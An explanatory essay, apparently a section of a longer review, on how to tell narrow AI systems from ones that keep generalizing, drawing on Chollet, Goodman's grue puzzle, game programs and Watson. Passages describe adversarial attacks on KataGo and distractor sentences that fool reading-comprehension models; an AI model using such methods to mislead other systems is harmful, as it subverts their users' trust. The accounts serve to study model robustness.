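# Telling a Narrow AI System from One That Will Keep Generalizing

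## What separates a narrow system from one that keeps generalizing

In machine learning, generalization means success on cases that were not in the data a system learned from. The new cases may be much like the old ones, as when a program trained on thousands of cat photographs is given another, or they may come from a domain that is entirely new to the system. A narrow system does well only on the kinds of task its developers built or trained it for, while other systems, or their successors, also succeed at kinds of task nobody prepared them for.

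Two systems can get the same test score even if only one will keep generalizing. Suppose each answers nine in ten questions on a hard examination. One has reached a plateau, where more training, data or computing power brings little further gain. The other, or a later version of it, will go on to master subjects the examination left out. A candidate signature is something an observer can check today that someone has proposed as a sign of whether a system's competence will spread to new domains.

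*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the problem with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorizes her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. On an ordinary day Alice gets around as well as Beth, perhaps faster, and they differ only when one of them has to drive somewhere new. The essay recommends judging generality by how much something learns, not how much it knows. That is sensible, but it leaves open what the "something" is, which for AI systems depends on how developers make them.

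### How current systems acquire their skills

Most current AI systems are built on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The training distribution is the range of cases that the training examples come from, along with how often each case occurs. If a network was trained only on daylight photographs, a photograph taken at night is outside its training distribution, or "out-of-distribution".

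The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips run the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Fine-tuning is shorter and adapts the pretrained model, for instance to radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards the good ones and penalizes the bad. When an automatic check can score the answer, as in mathematics and programming, developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Last, they surround the model with software, which many engineers call a harness, that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

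According to the same report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use. This shift affects how to interpret test scores, because developers use nearly all the data they can get in pretraining but have to choose what the model will practice in reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, who leads the AI company SSI, suggested in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that developers inadvertently take inspiration for these choices from the tests they want a new model to do well on. He offered this as a possible explanation for why models did so well on tests but had so much less economic effect. If he is right, high scores partly reflect which tasks developers chose for training.

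### Model, method and line of models

People often use "the system" to mean one trained model, the training method that produced it, or the line of models that developers build by improving the method. Any of these may generalize, and a conclusion about one need not hold for the others.

AlphaZero is the clearest example of a general training method that produces narrow models. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a program that was given only the rules, started from random play, and within 24 hours played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. But a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, and people still had to design the input and output layers separately for each game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could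 not even play checkers, and its method was hardly more general. An observer who tested only the finished chess programs would have found both narrow, and would have had to rerun AlphaZero's training on another game to see the difference.

A series of models can also come to handle a wider range of tasks even if each model generalizes only modestly. According to Andrew Ng's letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, researchers at a leading laboratory who want its model to handle a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare may slowly find, generate and clean data for it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments where it can practice. Ng expects these piecemeal additions, together with the models' limited generalization, to keep progress rapid. If he is right, a plateau in one trained model is weak evidence that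 its successors will plateau too.

A general method can also produce a line of models that stalls. Pretraining is about as general as any method found so far, since the same recipe yields skill in hundreds of subjects, yet Sutskever argued that it must eventually run out of data. Test results, moreover, apply only to the version tested. Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a result from one build does not carry over to a later build just because the product name is the same. Two versions may behave differently even if they share training data.

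### Chollet's ladder

Generalization is a matter of degree. The most widely used scale comes from François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which puts programs that do not generalize at all at the bottom. For example, a tic-tac-toe program that runs through every possible position faces no uncertainty, so it never meets anything new.

The next level is local generalization, or robustness. A system at this level can handle new cases from a familiar distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after seeing a dense sample of examples. An image classifier does this when it sorts new pictures of cats and dogs after learning from many labeled ones. Broad generalization, or flexibility, covers a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples are a car that drives itself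 anywhere and a household robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization, the highest level, is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet knew of no examples outside biology, and thought that even the most advanced AI of 2019 arguably fell short of the broad level. That second judgment predates today's general-purpose models, but the scale does not depend on it.

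Even the highest level of generalization has limits. People do much worse when asked to find the longest route through a set of points instead of the shortest, and a very simple rule then beats them. For that reason, Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalization across the range of tasks that humans deal with, and regards universal ability as the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further, doubting that humans are truly general and arguing that AI should specialize. Yet they propose aiming for an intelligence that can *learn* to exceed humans at anything important humans do. Such a system could consist of narrow trained models produced by a very broad method. We therefore still need to tell narrow systems from ones that will keep generalizing, and their proposal makes it more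 important to say whether a claim concerns the model or the method.

### New to the system, or new to its developers

Chollet's other distinction is about who a task must be new to. System-centric generalization is success in situations the system itself has not encountered. Developer-aware generalization is stricter because the situations must be new to both the system and its developers, which amounts to counting the developers as part of the system.

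The stricter standard exists because developers can do the generalizing themselves. Suppose an engineer studies a puzzle from an intelligence test, works out the trick and writes it into a program. The program can then solve new puzzles of that type, even though the only intelligence involved was the engineer's. In people, we can fairly safely infer general ability from skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general capacity to learn it, but a machine may have acquired the same skill without one.

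Chollet describes two ways developers can give a system more skill without making it generalize better. They can build in knowledge or supply more training data. He imagines a lookup table that answers every new input by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited examples, the table could master any video game but would generalize as poorly as it did at the start. He formally defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Sutskever made a similar point to Patel by comparing two students who both do very well in programming contests. One practiced for 10,000 hours and memorized every technique, while the other practiced for perhaps 100. Patel thought the second would have the better career. Sutskever agreed, adding that current models resemble the first student and generalize "dramatically worse than people".

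This was an expert's impression, supported by an analogy rather than a measurement. The analogy is also weaker than it seems. Ten thousand hours of practice make a student's contest result uninformative about breadth, because students with and without broad talent could both reach it that way. The practice doesn't make the student narrow. Similarly, when a model has practiced heavily on the kind of task in a test, its score is equally weak evidence for or against breadth.

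Either standard is hard to apply to a current language model. The pretraining data, which covers much of the public web, may include some form of a "new" task without anyone knowing. Sutskever similarly said that when a model makes a mistake, it is difficult to tell whether the pretraining data happened to support that case poorly. Developer-aware novelty is a little easier to arrange, since a tester can invent tasks and keep them secret. This standard also changes the assessment of the laboratories that Ng describes. If their staff prepare data for each new skill, much of the generalizing is done by the laboratory, including its staff.

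### Why a score cannot settle the matter

A logical problem underlies these practical difficulties. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised it in the 1940s. Every emerald examined so far is green. Suppose we call an emerald "grue" if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or first examined after that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for the next emerald first examined after that date.

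Reynolds applies this to AI tests. Say a model answers most of the questions on a legal benchmark, each of which comes with the relevant texts attached. We could describe its success as general legal reasoning, as skill at answering legal questions when someone supplies the texts, or as skill at recognizing patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every scored item, and a thousand more questions from the same template may not distinguish between them. They imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law, comparing sources and citing them.

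Goodman argued that preferring the simplest hypothesis does not rule out "grue", however contrived it looks, because simplicity depends on the vocabulary one starts with. For people who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", "green" needs a complicated definition with a date in it. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) applies the puzzle to neural networks. In its example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training picture. The network could have learned the intended rule, or a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow.

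| Picture | Corner pixel | In the training data? | Intended rule | Rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red | Yes | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red | Yes | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | No | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | No | Dog | Cat |

No one seriously expects a practical classifier to fail in this way, as Aaronson and colleagues say. Its success must come from which rules the learning algorithm favors by default, because the training data do not explain it.

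Real networks do learn different rules from the same data when the rules are less contrived. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. A network could fit all the training strings by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets nested properly. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings like those in training. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "))((())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but do not nest properly. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, and another rejected most. A small third cluster judged them by the first bracket alone, a rule too inaccurate to explain those networks' scores on the earlier held-out strings.

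Larger language models have shown the same thing. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on one dataset of sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. On the standard test, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On pairs that swap subject and object (does "the doctor visited the lawyer" imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"?), they scored between 0 and 66.2 percent. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models that differed only in their random starting point often scored either 0 or 100 percent on unfamiliar sentences, depending on which grammatical rule they had learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains the general problem. Developers choose among models by testing them on held-out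 cases from the training distribution, which cannot distinguish models that differ only on other cases. These experiments show that models with nearly equal test scores can generalize very differently, but the models were far smaller than today's, so the results are weak evidence of how often a leading model learns the wrong rule.

### What more domains add

A broader test measures generality only to the extent that its tasks remain representative of those the model will meet. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines generality as a model's expected performance over a whole environment of tasks, written $E_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$, where $f_M(t)$ is the performance of model $M$ on task $t$ and $Q$ gives the probability of meeting each task. A benchmark measures performance on a fixed subset of those tasks, and nobody can draw a fair sample of the tasks that people will want done in five years.

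A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general capability. Reynolds notes that its success could instead depend on familiar interfaces, overlap with the training data, short tasks or the absence of tools. Adding a fifth domain in the same format would not rule out any of these narrower explanations. Chollet had similarly objected to multi-task benchmarks because developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for each.

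None of this makes prediction hopeless. Reynolds uses Goodman's term "projectibility" for the question whether a particular step from observed to unobserved cases has enough support. The answer attaches to the step, so the same score may strongly support a claim about further questions from one template and barely support a claim about professional work. Support can come from sampling the target cases directly, or from deliberately varying a feature that might matter. It can also come from background knowledge about which differences are likely to matter, and from repeating the result on a new family of tasks, a new line of models or a later period. What these have in common is that they look for a place where the rival hypotheses already disagree. A useful signature has to do the same, and researchers have looked for one in several places:

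- the conditions under which learning theory guarantees success outside the training distribution
- transfer, meaning a gain or loss on one task caused by training on another
- in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt with no change to its weights
- success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, such as the puzzles in Chollet's ARC tests
- the shape of the curve as models, data and computing power grow
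- correlations between scores on unrelated tests
- structures inside the network that reveal which rule it has learned
- performance in real work, compared with performance on tests

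## Past predictions about game-playing programs

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when machines would master particular games and what their success would mean. Most of those predictions can now be compared with what happened, which helps show whether the signs people relied on distinguished narrow systems from ones that would keep generalizing.

### Chess and the core of intellect

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote an early chess program called NSS. In a 1958 paper they suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. Simon had already gone further in a 1957 speech written with Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech as saying that the world already contained machines "that think, that learn,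 and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* records that the published text also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing.

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He speculated that a program able to do so would be generally intelligent, and as temperamental as a person. Asked for a game, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

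IBM's Deep Blue tested both ideas. It beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in May 1997, forty years after Simon's speech, but it could not discuss poetry.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) explain in *Deep Blue* how their machine worked. Like other chess programs, it looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored each position it reached, and chose the move that led to the best score it could force. It had 480 chips designed for chess, and in its longer searches during the match against Kasparov it averaged 126 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001) gives the speeds in *A Gamut of Games* as 200 million positions a second for the machine and 2 for Kasparov.

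The scores came from about 8,000 patterns that the chips could recognize, such as a rook on a column with no pawns in its way. People wrote and tuned most of these by hand. Grandmasters prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions. A database of 700,000 grandmaster games nudged the machine toward moves that experts favored, and stored tables covered every position with five or fewer pieces. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996. The team decided its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the scoring, adding patterns to address problems in the 1996 games.

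Almost none of this could be reused outside chess. Even the circuit that generated Deep Blue's moves was an eight-by-eight grid, matching the squares of a chessboard. A team that wanted to play Go would have needed new chips, new patterns and new experts. It would also have faced a much larger search, since a Go player typically has around 250 legal moves and a chess player around 35. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, observed that chess programs depend on the game's limited branching (quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*). Later systems kept the general idea of looking ahead, but Deep Blue had taken much of its search technique from earlier chess programs. Most of what its makers added between the two matches was knowledge of chess.

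Observers could have noticed before the rematch that Deep Blue was a narrow system. After the 1996 match, Davis had already listed things that it could not do, such as saying whether a bishop now on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or answering "What is checkmate?" A beginner who has just learned the rules can answer both. The test is slightly unfair, because nobody had given Deep Blue a way to take questions. It is still a good kind of test, because it distinguishes a player with a general understanding of chess from a machine that only calculates moves.

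Davis still thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, that a reasoner who can abstract adapts far better than one who cannot. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering toward those positions. Davis allowed that a later program might overcome this within chess, as happened a year later. Hofstadter lost interest in the milestone. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he said, according to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, because its play explained nothing about how people understand a chessboard.

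The early forecasters interpreted a machine's skill as they would a person's, a mistake Chollet warns against. Chess is hard for humans, but it turned out that a machine could play it well by working differently from how people do.

### One design for 49 Atari games

In 2015 the AI laboratory DeepMind presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, which looked like the opposite of Deep Blue. It received only the pixels on the screen and the score. A neural network estimated how much future score each joystick action would lead to, and trial and error gradually corrected the estimates. Using the same algorithm, network design and settings for 49 Atari 2600 games, DQN reached a level comparable to that of a professional games tester.

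Each game required training a new network, though no one had to write a list of patterns for it, and a network trained on one game could not play the other 48. The figure of 49 therefore measures the breadth of the training method. Anyone who read it as the breadth of a trained agent would have expected the agent to have at least some tolerance for small changes within a game.

Kansky and colleagues tested that expectation in *Schema Networks* (2017) using Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They trained A3C, a later algorithm than DQN that also learns by trial and error, on the standard game and then had it play altered versions with no further training. It played poorly when they just shifted the paddle, and also when they put a wall in the middle of the screen. The researchers concluded that it had not learned that its actions move the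 paddle and that the paddle moves the ball. Their own system, built to learn such causal rules, did better on every variation.

That A3C agent may have failed because it had seen only 200,000 frames of Breakout. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) makes this explanation much less likely, because it describes an A3C agent that scored over 400 points on the original game but at most 3 on variants with the same dynamics. The experimenters then continued training the agent on the variants, but none of their methods transferred its skill, and in some cases the earlier training made learning worse.

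A person who was good at Breakout would hardly notice most of these changes. The agents had practiced on a single fixed layout, and their training did not reward rules that would also work on others. Their failure may have been due more to this narrow training than to a limit of the algorithm, which is why researchers later trained agents on many automatically generated levels. Whatever the cause, moving the paddle was an easy test that exposed a weakness the 400-point scores did not show.

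### Go, and a method that kept spreading

Before 2016, people who forecast computer Go mostly extended the recent trend. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year and at this rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated probability that a program would beat a top professional rose from about 30 percent to 90 percent after DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the professional Fan Hui. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

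The trend misled forecasters because it reflected what small teams had achieved with older methods. By late 2015 Google and Facebook were both investing in the problem, and forecasters could have known that. But they could not have inferred from the investment whether the new programs would be useful for anything except Go.

Later programs were more informative about whether a system would keep generalizing. The original AlphaGo learned from expert games and combined a network that proposed moves, a network that evaluated positions, and a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used a single network and no human games. It played against itself, using search to improve on the network's proposed moves. The network then learned to imitate the search's choices and predict the winner, which made the next round of search better. AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after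 three days of this training.

AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and shogi. MuZero, published in 2020, planned with a learned model of how each game responds to moves instead of the game's rules, which let DeepMind use one method for Go, chess, shogi and Atari. Each successive version needed less from its developers and worked on more games, but each trained network still played only one game.

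### How to beat a superhuman program

Superhuman play turned out to be less general than it looked, even within Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could place stones or pass, like any player, and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies.

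Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers blocked that method, a new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat in time. This "cyclic" attack won 95.7 percent of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits, or search steps, per move, which is already enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, the attacker still won 72 percent.

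The attackers played Go so badly that amateurs beat them easily. But human experts could learn the cyclic attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against the attack. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start some practice games from hand-made positions containing rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new attackers against each resulting program.

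| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" (not cyclic) | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
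| The same program | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't take one back because a rule forbids repeating positions. The defenses did help, as the 4 percent in the table suggests. They made attacks harder to find, and some attacks worked less well when the program searched more. Defended programs also almost always beat the attacks they had trained on. But changing the size of the ring or the group inside it often made the attack work again. To a human player, these versions are only subtly different and equally easy to handle.

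The failure resembles that of the networks in the bracket experiment, which fitted their training strings with a rule that broke down on other strings. KataGo must have some way of judging whether a group of stones is safe, and its judgments are excellent on positions that arise when it plays itself but badly wrong on large rings. KataGo's developer suspected that the convolutional network was judging safety by a local calculation that does not extend to large groups. The transformer's losses count against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and way of reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose the error.

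The win rates alone should not change an estimate of KataGo's breadth much. The attackers searched at length for a weakness in an opponent that could not adapt, and KataGo remains far stronger than any human in ordinary games. Broad systems share this weakness with narrow ones. As Tseng and colleagues point out, image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. The poor results of the defenses are better evidence. A novice can learn to avoid the ring from a short explanation, but KataGo trained on many examples and remained vulnerable to variations of the attack. This directly shows how far a lesson generalizes within one game. It is much weaker evidence about the training method, which was being extended to new games even though it produced networks with this flaw.

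### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued since 2008 about how suddenly a single AI system might outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Part of the disagreement was about where broad ability comes from. Yudkowsky emphasized architecture, his term for the basic design of a mind. Hanson thought broad ability would depend more on a large store of accumulated knowledge and on many specialized parts.

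In October 2017, Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* took the new program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He argued that if the knowledge of Go people had built up over centuries were a barrier to rapid progress, discarding it should have made the program worse, or at least slowed its progress. DeepMind discarded all of it, simplified the design, and got a stronger player after three days. He also thought Hanson's view implied that DeepMind would need components from a large market of other companies, which it did not.

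Yudkowsky called AlphaGo obviously less general than a human, and argued that this helped his case. If progress could be this fast and depend this little on human knowledge before anyone had found the trick behind human generality, he found it hard to see why progress should become slow and piecemeal afterward. He also anticipated the objection that Go is a closed world where a program can practice against itself forever. He wrote that people who relied on this difference between Go and the real world should state it as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

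Hanson replied that computer science has been producing simple, general and superhuman tools for decades. Computers sort lists better than any person, and linear regression makes better predictions than people do in many fields. None of these tools brought machines close to human breadth, and Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another of them. Most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is most of the work. On this view, the success of one narrow program with a simple design is little evidence either way, and it is better to examine how complicated the broadest available systems had to be.

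Hanson's reply is strong against the claim that Go showed generality was near. His view already allowed for narrow tools that improve quickly without human knowledge, so AlphaGo Zero could not count heavily against it. His reply is weaker as a reason to ignore the episode. A sorting algorithm only sorts, but DeepMind reran nearly the same procedure on chess and shogi within about two months. The simpler program was also the better one, which would be unexpected if strength came from adding specialized parts. Hanson could correctly answer that chess, shogi and Go are very similar compared with the range of work in an economy.

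The argument depends on whether the method's requirements hold outside games. AlphaZero needed exact rules, a clear result and unlimited practice, which Go provides but most jobs do not. Neither writer could tell from Go alone how many other domains would meet these requirements, or how easily later methods could do without them, as MuZero did when it planned without being given the rules.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the whole debate, counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky on the role of human knowledge. It gives more weight to GPT-4, a much broader system, which favors Hanson because OpenAI trained it on a large share of everything people have written. It also finds that the original statements were too vague for either man to claim victory on this question. Yudkowsky had conceded that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting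 against the speed of its progress.

### Which signs worked

Level of play was almost useless for judging a program's breadth, though it was the sign people trusted most. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both reached world-class chess, but only AlphaZero's method went on to other games. The prestige of the game was no better as a sign. The number of games mastered helped in judging how broadly a method applied, but it was misleading as a measure of any single network's breadth. Forecasters who extrapolated from past progress were predicting only skill at Go, and their predictions were poor.

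Two simple checks would have led to better predictions. The first, for a trained system, is to change something that a competent person would barely notice, or to ask for something else that anyone with the skill should be able to do. Davis's bishop question, the shifted paddle and the unfamiliar ring are all examples. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 are now designed around this idea and use games that the system has not seen before. The second check, for a method, is to ask how much of its success came from people who knew the game, and then to run it on another game. Deep Blue relied on eight thousand hand-tuned patterns, which was a reason to doubt that its method would work on other games. AlphaZero's results in shogi were a good reason to expect that its method would.

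These checks pick signs in hindsight to match a handful of outcomes, and quite different signs might match just as well. The cases are also closely related, since all of them are games with a clear score and DeepMind built most of the systems that generalized. They are famous because they surprised people or settled an argument, while programs that mastered a minor game and, as expected, did nothing else are forgotten. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reduces this selection problem by scoring one long document instead of gathering memorable quotations, though its author warns that he may have missed important statements. No one has done the same for game-playing programs by collecting all the forecasts from a period, including the dull ones, and checking which signs did better than chance.

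Without such a record, people can easily draw too broad a lesson from Deep Blue. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a passage reproduced on the wiki page *Douglas Hofstadter*, describes the past few decades as a series of surprises at how much AI can do without being generally intelligent. He adds that some systems can now both play chess well and discuss poetry, which a careful reader of that history might have thought impossible by 2017.

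## Past predictions about question-answering and language systems

People can use language to talk about anything, so skill with language seemed like better evidence of breadth than skill at a game. Some forecasters still wrongly expected a system that scored high on language questions to do well at quite different work. Others saw a system make silly mistakes and wrongly concluded that its whole method had reached a limit.

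### Watson wins a quiz show

According to Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in a match played in January 2011 and aired a month later. Contestants get clues on nearly any subject, often with puns, and lose money for wrong answers. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported that week that IBM was using the show to measure how well Watson handled complicated language across many topics. IBM was already planning to use Watson for medical diagnosis.

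Watson's range of topics really was wide. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, found 2,500 distinct types of answer, such as "country" or "film", in a sample of 20,000 clues. The 200 most common types covered less than half the sample, so the team could not get far by writing out knowledge for each type by hand. But nearly all the clues called for the same kind of work, which was to find a name or short phrase that some document already connected with the facts in the clue. Watson did this by collecting possible answers and ranking them:

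1. It analyzed the clue to work out what type of answer to look for, and whether to split the clue into parts.
2. It searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news and literature, and extracted several hundred candidate answers. For about 85 percent of clues, the right answer was among the top 250.
3. A quick filter cut the candidates to about 100.
4. Watson searched again for passages that supported each remaining candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence.
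5. It merged duplicates, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores to rank the answers and estimate the chance that the top one was right. It had learned how much weight to give each score from practice questions with known answers.
6. If the estimate was high enough, it pressed the buzzer.

One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and Watson's search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." Programs that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. Another program compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence, and it scored Nixon higher because he was the one pardoned.

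The team also had some evidence that its design would work elsewhere. In 2008 it tried the software on questions from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search and question-answering systems. The software got about 35 percent right at first. The team then spent a few weeks adding parts from two older systems and retraining the ranking, which raised the score to more than 60 percent. Neither older system had done as well on the questions it was built for. This was a success, but TREC questions also asked for short facts, so they were not very different from trivia.

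### Watson goes into medicine

Four years after the match, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that the predicted medical revolution had not yet happened. Part of the reason was that the answer to a patient's case is seldom written in one place. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, give the example of a 32-year-old woman with diabetes and failing kidneys, whose hemoglobin is low although her red blood cells look normal. A doctor can reason that low hemoglobin means anemia and that normal-looking cells narrow down the type. One cause of that type is a shortage of erythropoietin, which the kidneys produce. Each of these facts may be in a different document, none of which mentions this patient.

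Lally and colleagues built WatsonPaths to get around this problem. It broke a case into smaller questions, put them to Watson, and combined the answers. They tested it on 500 multiple-choice questions from material that medical students use to prepare for exams. WatsonPaths got 48.0 percent right, compared with 42.0 percent for a version of Watson adapted to medicine, 30.6 percent for a simple word search, and about 19.8 percent expected from guessing. The skill that let Watson beat trivia champions therefore carried over in part, but both systems still got most of the questions wrong.

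Watson had also done well on the show because its confidence estimates usually kept it from buzzing in with a wrong answer. Lally and colleagues explain that good confidence estimates depend on training with a representative set of questions and answers, which they did not have for the smaller questions that a patient's case breaks down into. Ari Caroline, who worked with Watson at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, says in Aventine's *How IBM's Big Bet Failed* that Watson made recommendations even when it did not have enough information, and that it was frequently wrong.

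Hospital records made Watson's task harder. In slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, someone who helped train Watson described records full of misspellings, inconsistent abbreviations and text that doctors had pasted from other notes. Lists of a patient's problems often contradicted themselves.

The treatment recommendations of Watson for Oncology, IBM's main cancer product, came entirely from training by a couple dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The doctors needed nearly six years to cover seven types of cancer. In Chollet's terms, they were doing much of the generalizing. At a Danish hospital, the recommendations agreed with those of local doctors only about 33 percent of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. In other countries, agreement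 was as high as 96 percent for some cancers. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent more than three years and $60 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it.

In January 2022, the investment firm Francisco Partners announced that it would buy health data and analytics assets from IBM's Watson Health business (Francisco Partners, 2022). The price was reportedly more than $1 billion, and the deal excluded the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

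Watson's commercial failure is weak evidence about generalization, because messy records and differences in medical practice between countries would have caused problems for a much broader system too. The exam questions are better evidence, since they were clean text with a short list of possible answers. IBM had focused on how many subjects Watson could handle, but the number of kinds of question it could answer mattered more.

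### "Human-level" reading

In 2016, Stanford researchers released SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph, so a system only has to select it. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly passed the human score for selecting exactly the right words, and some news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were becoming better readers than people.

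Six months earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had given a good reason to doubt such headlines. They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph that the systems were asked about. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered "John Elway" from the original paragraph. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

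A program wrote most of these sentences. It changed names, numbers and other words in the question so that the question was about something else, chose a fake answer of the right type, and combined the changed question and fake answer into a statement. Paid workers then fixed the grammar and removed sentences that conflicted with the true answer.

Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems, scoring each by how much its selected words overlapped with the correct answer. When they used the most damaging of up to five added sentences, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because having up to five chances to make a careless mistake made one more likely. With one added sentence picked at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the systems' average still fell to about 47.

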